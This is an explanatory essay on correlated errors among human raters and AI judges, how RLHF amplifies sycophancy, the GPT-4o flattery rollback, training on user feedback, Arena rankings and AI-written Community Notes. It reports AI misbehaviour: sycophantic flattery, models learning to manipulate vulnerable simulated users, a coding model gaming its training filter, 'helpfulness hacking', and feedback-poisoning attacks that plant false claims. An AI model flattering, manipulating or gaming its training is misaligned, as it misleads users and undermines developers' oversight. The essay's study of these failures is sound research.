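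All these estimation tasks involved numbers, so people could move their estimates part of the way towards one another's, whereas a rater choosing between two answers can only keep their choice or switch. The experiments are therefore better evidence about herding in numerical estimates, such as how many people need water, than about herding in preference labels.

### What happens after a note appears

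When Community Notes publishes a note, everyone can see what the crowd has decided. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. As more ratings came in, 13,202 of them (30.2 per cent) lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or came from an account with many followers.

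The researchers compared the ratings in the four hours before and after a note appeared. They grouped raters by how closely their past ratings resembled those of the note's writer. About 27 per cent of the ratings came from people with similar views, 8 per cent from people with opposing views, and the rest from a middle group. For each 15-minute interval, the researchers subtracted the number of "not helpful" ratings from the number of "helpful" ones, then estimated how far this difference jumped when the note appeared.

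| Raters, compared with the note's writer | All displayed notes | Notes that stayed | Notes that later disappeared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Similar views** | +0.148 | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| **Middle group** | +0.139 | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| **Opposing views** | −0.032 | −0.011 | −0.083 |

The writer's opponents moved against the published verdict while the writer's allies became more supportive, which is polarisation. Simple herding would have moved all three groups towards the verdict. Some people in the middle group may have herded, but that can't explain why the opponents became more hostile. It also can't explain why so many notes disappeared, since herding would have helped them stay up. The bridging algorithm requires support from both sides, so a small number of opponents can outweigh many new supporters.

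These changes could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The number of ratings rose by 39 per cent when a note appeared, and by 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. If a group goes from four "helpful" and two "not helpful" ratings to eight and four, its surplus of "helpful" ratings rises from two to four, although the proportion is the same. Publication may also have brought the note to people who liked the original post and resented seeing it corrected.

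When the researchers reran X's algorithm without the opponents' ratings, the estimated helpfulness of the notes that had disappeared rose more than that of the others. This supports the view that opponents helped make those notes disappear, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong to do so. The researchers think most of the notes were sound, partly because earlier work found that the algorithm usually selects accurate ones. They could not separate honest disagreement from bias or organised campaigns.

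### Shared mistakes among people who work apart

A paid rater who sees only two answers and a set of instructions can't follow her colleagues' votes. But the company gives all its raters the same instructions, and may also give them the same test questions, bonus rules and software. Any of these can lead raters who have never met to make the same mistake.

**Instructions.** Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer the more detailed answer. In 90 out of 100 pairs that answer is better, and each rater has a 10 per cent chance of choosing the worse one. In the other ten the extra detail is wrong or unhelpful, and each rater has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the worse answer. Each rater is wrong 18 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between raters' errors is 0.39. A hundred of these raters therefore provide about as much information as two and a half independent ones. A majority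 vote would correct the errors in the 90 pairs, but it would get the other ten wrong however many raters the developer hired.

Some of this agreement is deliberate. If a company tells raters to choose short answers, their agreement shows that they understood the instruction, but it does not show that the company's users like short answers. The format of the task can have a similar influence. Xu and colleagues cite research suggesting that raters who choose between two answers tend to favour assertive ones.

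Raters who learn which answers pass a company's hidden tests have a reason to apply the same standards to the rest of their work. If one expert wrote all the test answers and preferred formal language, a hundred raters could learn to prefer it too, and the company would be paying for a hundred opinions that were not independent.

**Rewards for agreement.** A company might pay a rater a bonus of 10 cents whenever her label matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. If she prefers the short answer about the necklaces but expects 70 per cent of her colleagues to choose the long one, an honest label would earn her 3 cents on average, and choosing the long answer would earn her 7. If everyone reasons this way, all the raters will choose the long answer, including the 30 per cent who prefer the short one. The chance that two raters agree rises from 58 to 100 per cent, but the company can no longer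 tell from the labels that anyone preferred the short answer.

When a rater follows a guess about how her colleagues will vote, the effect is the same as herding, though it isn't quite herding because she can't see their votes. New members of Community Notes face a milder form of this pressure, because their ratings must match enough eventual verdicts before X lets them write notes. Even rewards that aren't explicitly for agreement can encourage it. As its title suggests, *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* links self-serving rewards to conformity.

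A company may show raters an AI model's proposed label, or raters may consult a chatbot themselves. Suppose each rater alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and the model 90 per cent. If raters accept the model's suggestion without checking it in 60 per cent of cases, their individual accuracy rises to 86 per cent.

The majority vote nevertheless becomes less accurate. With 101 raters working alone, the majority would almost never be wrong. With the suggestions, about 68 per cent of raters choose the wrong answer whenever the model does, so the majority is wrong on about a tenth of the pairs. A company that measured only individual accuracy would think the suggestions had helped. In this example, the majority can still correct the model's mistakes as long as raters accept fewer than three in eight suggestions unchecked.

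Asking several different models reduces the problem less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. About half of the errors on those items were wrongly reported contradictions. Some of the official answers may have been wrong, which would make the judges' errors look more correlated than they were.

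*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, similarly reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

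These measurements come from models, and people's mistakes may be less alike. But the measurements apply to raters who copy a chatbot's verdict, and they suggest that these raters will share many errors even if they use rival companies' chatbots.

Outsiders have little information for measuring the correlation among the people who label data for the largest developers. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. By contrast, the HelpSteer2 dataset, which originally included only the average of five annotators' scores, now includes the individual scores, so researchers can check which annotators tend to give similar scores.

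### When agreement is a good sign

In the example of the instruction to prefer detail, two raters would agree 82 per cent of the time both on the 90 pairs where the instruction was right and on the ten where it was wrong. A developer who looked only at agreement could not tell the two groups apart.

Agreement is better evidence of quality when the raters could easily have disagreed, as when a nurse, a pharmacist and a patient each look up a drug dose in different places. The type of question also matters, because people's tastes differ. If raters agree completely about the necklaces, a developer should suspect that something other than taste is deciding the labels.

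A developer can test for herding by dividing raters into groups that can't see one another's work, as in the song experiment. If the groups reach different results about the same answers, early votes may be steering the later ones. But if all the groups have the same instructions, they will make the same mistakes and appear to confirm each other. The developer would also have to vary the instructions, or ask some raters only which answer they would rather receive.

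If raters need to talk, perhaps because one of them knows something about medicine, the developer can record everyone's judgement before the discussion. These first labels show how much the raters agreed independently, and any later changes show who persuaded whom. Xu and colleagues suggest courts as a model for cases that need a single decision, because outvoted judges can put their reasons on record. An outvoted rater who has spotted a dangerous dose could also record their reasons.

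AI suggestions are the easiest influence to test. The company can withhold them from a random share of pairs and compare the labels, or include a few suggestions it knows are wrong. If raters accept the wrong suggestions nearly as often as the right ones, they are not checking, and their agreement is no evidence that the labels are correct.

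## How training and leaderboards amplify raters' shared errors

RLHF can turn a weak preference that many raters share into something a model does almost every time, much as retweeting can amplify a rumour. In both cases, signals that aren't independent are counted as if they were, as when the reader mistook ten copies of a rumour for ten separate reports.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. One possible answer praises the plan, and another points out that its costs don't add up. If the aim is to help the user and 60 out of 100 raters prefer the praise, those 60 have made the same error. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

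### From a small majority to a habit

The Bradley-Terry formula fits a 60 to 40 split with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5, which is about 0.41. The developer then adjusts the model to earn higher scores, but also penalises it for moving too far from its original answers. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between the two aims is

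$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and the symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The scaling cancels out when we compare two answers, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, which is the same as $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

| Penalty strength, β | Odds of flattery multiply by | Flattery after training, if it began at 10% | If it began at 50% |
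|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 46% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 87% | 98% |

If raters chose flattery 60 per cent of the time, the odds in its favour would be 1.5 to 1. A model that began with an even split would then flatter users 60 per cent of the time after training with β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, set at 1. With β at 0.1, the raters' weak preference would count ten times, as if it were ten independent reports, and the odds of flattery would rise to $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. Adding raters would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

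Developers often want this amplification. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the clearer of two explanations, users are better off with a model that gives the clearer one 98 per cent of the time. But the formula amplifies bad preferences in the same way.

The factor of 58 assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' split exactly, that every flattering answer scores 0.41 more than every honest one, and that training continues until it reaches the best compromise. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the same process under similar ideal conditions and note that real training only approximates them. The result also depends on how often the model flattered users before training. If it did so once in a thousand answers, a 58-fold increase in the odds would raise the rate to only about 5 per cent.

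Training can amplify even a much smaller shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters who are under sustained strain, perhaps from reading disturbing material, and begin to prefer comforting answers. If a fifth of all labels come from these raters, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. With β at 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of a comforting answer by 3.3. The numbers are only illustrative, and the paper has no direct evidence that strain changes preference labels in this way.

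Raters' feedback can make a model more flattering even when they prefer honesty overall. Suppose three-quarters of the flattering answers are mild and the rest are gushing. Raters choose mild flattery over an honest answer 60 per cent of the time, but gushing flattery only 10 per cent of the time, so honest answers win 52.5 per cent of the comparisons. Under very weak training pressure (β at 5), the odds of flattery fall by about 3 per cent. Under strong pressure (β at 0.1), they rise 43-fold, because the model replaces gushing flattery with the mild kind. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that strong and weak training can change a model's behaviour in opposite directions.

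### Does preference training really make models flatter?

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. As they increased the number of answers, the selected answers agreed with users' mistakes more often on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others. The same procedure can therefore reduce sycophancy when the reward model scores correcting the user higher, as it did on most of these questions.

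Picking the highest-scoring of several answers can amplify even a tiny lead in score. If a tenth of a model's answers flatter the user, and these always score higher than honest ones, then picking the top scorer of 16 will produce flattery 81 per cent of the time, whether the lead is 0.41 or 0.01.

The strongest evidence against blaming preference labels comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied three small models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They tested every version for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice.

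Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began. On the advice test, SmolLM3's sycophancy score rose from 41 to 77 per cent during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, then fell to 74 per cent after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five, the score fell or stayed about the same.

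These results show that preference training need not make sycophancy much worse, but they don't rule out a larger effect elsewhere. The three models learned from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and none was trained on live ratings from millions of users. The example answers may also have carried raters' tastes into the earlier stage, because developers sometimes write such examples with existing models that may already have learned from preference labels.

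### ChatGPT becomes too agreeable

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, supported their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update included changes to the model's memory and data, as well as an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

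OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these testers' impressions.

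Part of the problem was that the user trial counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. The trial also measured users' choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product. A model that had learned to please people in the moment would naturally do well in it. There were far fewer opinions from expert testers, but they were more independent of the training signal.

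OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early use, including users' feedback, and by Sunday had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the problem.

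User feedback therefore contributed to the error and also helped reveal it. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked one answer, while people who use a model for a few days can notice that it praises everything. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

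OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. Its explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but OpenAI gave it less than a week after withdrawing the update and called it an early assessment.

### Training on users' reactions

Meta ran a more controlled test on its chatbot, which lets people put a heart on a message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart. They then trained three versions of a chat model, keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same but giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and tested each on at least a million prompts.

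The version trained with a 0.1 weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more of them than the version trained without hearts, and the version with a 0.3 weight received 28 per cent more. Separate reward models scored both versions lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. The responses also became more cheerful. Users often left hearts at the end of a conversation, and a model trained with too much weight on hearts learned to write "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract them.

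People reacted with a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28 per cent increase raises that to roughly 1.3 in a thousand. The absence of a heart is weak evidence of what users thought, because most people never react. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, since people seldom put a heart on a message that refuses their request. They relied on the safety score to counteract this.

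Users who give feedback in good faith can still reward bad behaviour, because their questions may rest on mistaken beliefs they hold. Shapira and colleagues suspect that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens with user feedback and on Arena, but they have not tested this directly. If they are right, Cai and Li's proposed method for removing inattentive users would not solve the problem, because attentive users may also prefer answers that agree with them.

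Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this. However, real people may react less predictably than simulated ones.

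People can also reward answers that the developer is trying to prevent. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got around a chatbot's safety rules and then praised its harmful answer. Training that treated all praise as a sign of quality would reinforce that answer.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether users could deliberately plant false claims in a language model. Their simulated attackers could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. In one experiment with a small model, a tenth of 2,000 ratings were malicious. Afterwards, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51 to 65 per cent of multiple-choice questions, up from 5 per cent.

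The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests, it went back to what it had learned before the attack. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the false claim only 16 per cent of the time. Attackers were more successful at encouraging bad behaviour the model had already learned, such as writing insecure code. Companies may also filter feedback in ways these experiments did not include.

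In multiple-choice questions about financial news, 100 malicious ratings still had a strong effect when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and did not contradict the false claim. Something similar can happen with a false rumour that nobody else can check.

Live feedback has advantages too. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how people respond to its work. The company used to discard examples in which Composer called other programs incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls, which kept those examples out of training. Cursor argues that users with real work to finish help expose such tricks because they are less forgiving than an artificial test, and that each trick gives the company something to fix. This argument is more convincing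 for code, which either works or doesn't, than for praise of a user's business plan.

### How votes rank models on Arena

Arena ranks models by giving each one a score and adjusting the scores to fit the votes, much as a reward model does for answers. By convention, a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison, so a model that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with a rival is about 70 points ahead.

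The scores also link models that raters have never compared directly. If model A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the odds of A beating C should be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69 per cent chance. This assumes that one number can describe each model. If A is better at poetry and C at programming, the prediction will depend on what people ask.

A leaderboard can turn a small difference in votes into first and second place, which gives companies a reason to train their models to suit Arena's voters. If those voters slightly prefer longer or more flattering answers, the companies' models may all come to give such answers, even though the voters never influenced one another. Ranking alone doesn't amplify the preference, because a 60 per cent win rate remains 60 per cent.

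Companies can also gain an advantage by trying several versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena for letting some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and counted 27 that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error, but not a real lead gained by choosing the version that best suited voters' tastes.

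Arena replied that it invites all companies to submit more models, and that a company that tests fewer than another is not being treated unfairly. This answers the charge of favouritism better than it does the statistical objection. Even with that invitation, a small laboratory may not be able to afford to make 27 versions.

Dishonest voters are a separate threat. If two models have each won 1,000 votes against the other, another 100 votes for one of them would put it about 17 points ahead. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, because a cheat must recognise the model from its writing. If the site is equally likely to pick any of 100 models, a particular one will appear in about one pair out of 50, so a cheat would need about 5,000 visits to cast 100 votes on it. A program could make those visits, and some models have a recognisable style, so Arena still has to look for suspicious voting.

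### Training models to please both sides

Community Notes collects ratings in a form that could be used to train a model to write better notes. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose a three-step method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Some of them work on Community Notes at X.

1. A reward model reads a draft note and predicts how various kinds of rater would judge it.
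2. A program combines these predictions with the bridging algorithm to estimate the note's score, $i_n$.
3. The developer trains another model to write notes with higher estimated scores. People still rate the finished notes, and their ratings decide which ones X displays.

Ordinary RLHF would reward a note that pleased a large majority on one side, whereas this method would reward one that both sides were likely to find helpful. Like the bridging algorithm, though, it offers little protection against errors that both sides share. Suppose everyone is slightly more likely to approve a note with three links, whether or not the links support it. Training could then teach the model to put three links in every note, including false ones.

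Li and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A model might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well researched but are wrong, and better models could find convincing sources for almost any claim. Raters might then need help to check the notes. One proposal is for an AI model to criticise a note and another to defend it, while a person judges the argument.

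Training could also make notes dull. If one inoffensive style reliably earns a high score, training gives the model no incentive to try others. Li and colleagues suggest giving some reward for notes that take a new approach. They also worry that AI could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and that people may lose interest in writing notes if a machine is likely to write them first.

### Notes written by AI

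X began allowing AI writers in 2025, so there is now some evidence about how volunteers rate their work. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a writer that searched the web and X, assessed whether there was enough evidence for a note and, if so, drafted one. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker used more than 108,000 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. They had refined the writer's prompts and search steps beforehand, but had not trained it with community feedback.

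Raters generally preferred the AI notes. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences among raters and notes, the AI notes' average rating was about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about one point higher among right-leaning raters. The AI notes' advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, for which good sources were probably easier to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

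Even so, X displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. AI writers could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so people had often written first. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51, and the scoring formula holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18). X would also have displayed a slightly larger share of the AI notes, but that difference could have been due to chance.

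*AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers all the AI writers active between September 2025 and March 2026 and finds the opposite difference in display rates. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human ones. The human figure includes notes on posts that no AI writer tried to correct. Human writers also used about 18 per cent of their notes to say that a post was not misleading, which X never displays and AI writers cannot submit. Leaving these notes out raises the human rate to about 11 per cent, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

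The two comparisons are compatible. Li and Bakker's comparison is fairer for judging writing quality, because both kinds of note were about the same posts. R Street's comparison shows what share of each kind reached the public, which also depends on which posts the writers chose.

The raters were judging helpfulness, so neither result shows that AI notes are more accurate. In R Street's data, AI notes averaged 2.2 links and human notes 1.4. Readers could open the links to check the note, but raters in a hurry may just be impressed by how many there are.

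So far, AI writers seem to use volunteers' time more efficiently than human writers. Volunteers supplied about 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one. But AI writers waste some of that time by correcting jokes and other posts that need no correction. Volunteers complained that the note was not needed in 51 per cent of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42 per cent for human notes. If each of these complaints took a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, they took about 6,900 hours in total over seven months.

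By March 2026, AI had not clearly discouraged human writers, as some had feared. People still wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, while AI writers' monthly output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. R Street concluded that AI notes added to human work rather than replacing it, though the human total could stay steady even if some writers left and others joined.

AI writers' share of the notes that readers see has grown much faster. R Street put it at 14 per cent for the seven months. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, replied that the growing number of these notes showed that people valued them.

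Volunteers still decide which notes appear, so the eight contributors can't publish whatever they like. But they strongly influence which posts receive notes and which sources those notes cite. If several of them use the same model or search service, they may overlook the same false claims. Human volunteers can catch those claims only if enough of them still write notes.

### Correcting a tweet and correcting a model

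Anyone who sees a false tweet can reply to it, and other readers can see the reply. Users can't correct a rating error this way once a model has trained on it. Training combines the error with thousands of other labels, so there is no single message to reply to, and each user sees its effects in a private conversation. Someone whose business plan receives too much praise may not realise that the model also overpraises other people's plans.

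Developers therefore have to test the model for such errors. They can ask a factual question, then repeat it and add that the user believes a particular wrong answer. If the model is right the first time but agrees with the user the second time, the error comes from sycophancy, not ignorance. Tests like this catch only the errors their designers thought to look for, which is why OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

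Developers can deal with a known error in several ways. Adding standing instructions is quick but may only reduce the problem. Restoring an older version works if that version didn't have the fault, but it also removes any improvements that came with the update. To keep those improvements, developers have to retrain the model with better examples or a different reward.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example at the start, subtracting 0.41 would exactly cancel the advantage of flattery, so the odds of a flattering answer would stay as they were before training. They prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible.

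The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs. A detector that penalised all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who were right. The penalty also only stops sycophancy from increasing, so it would not remove any that the model had picked up earlier. If Yang and colleagues are right, that could be most of the model's sycophancy, and developers would also need to change the example answers they use before preference training.

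When a company replaces a faulty model, everyone who uses it afterwards gets the new version, whether or not they knew about the fault, while a tweet denying a rumour may miss most of the people who saw the rumour. But replacing the model does not change the answers people have already received. Someone who quit a job on a flattering chatbot's advice would have to learn about the error some other way.
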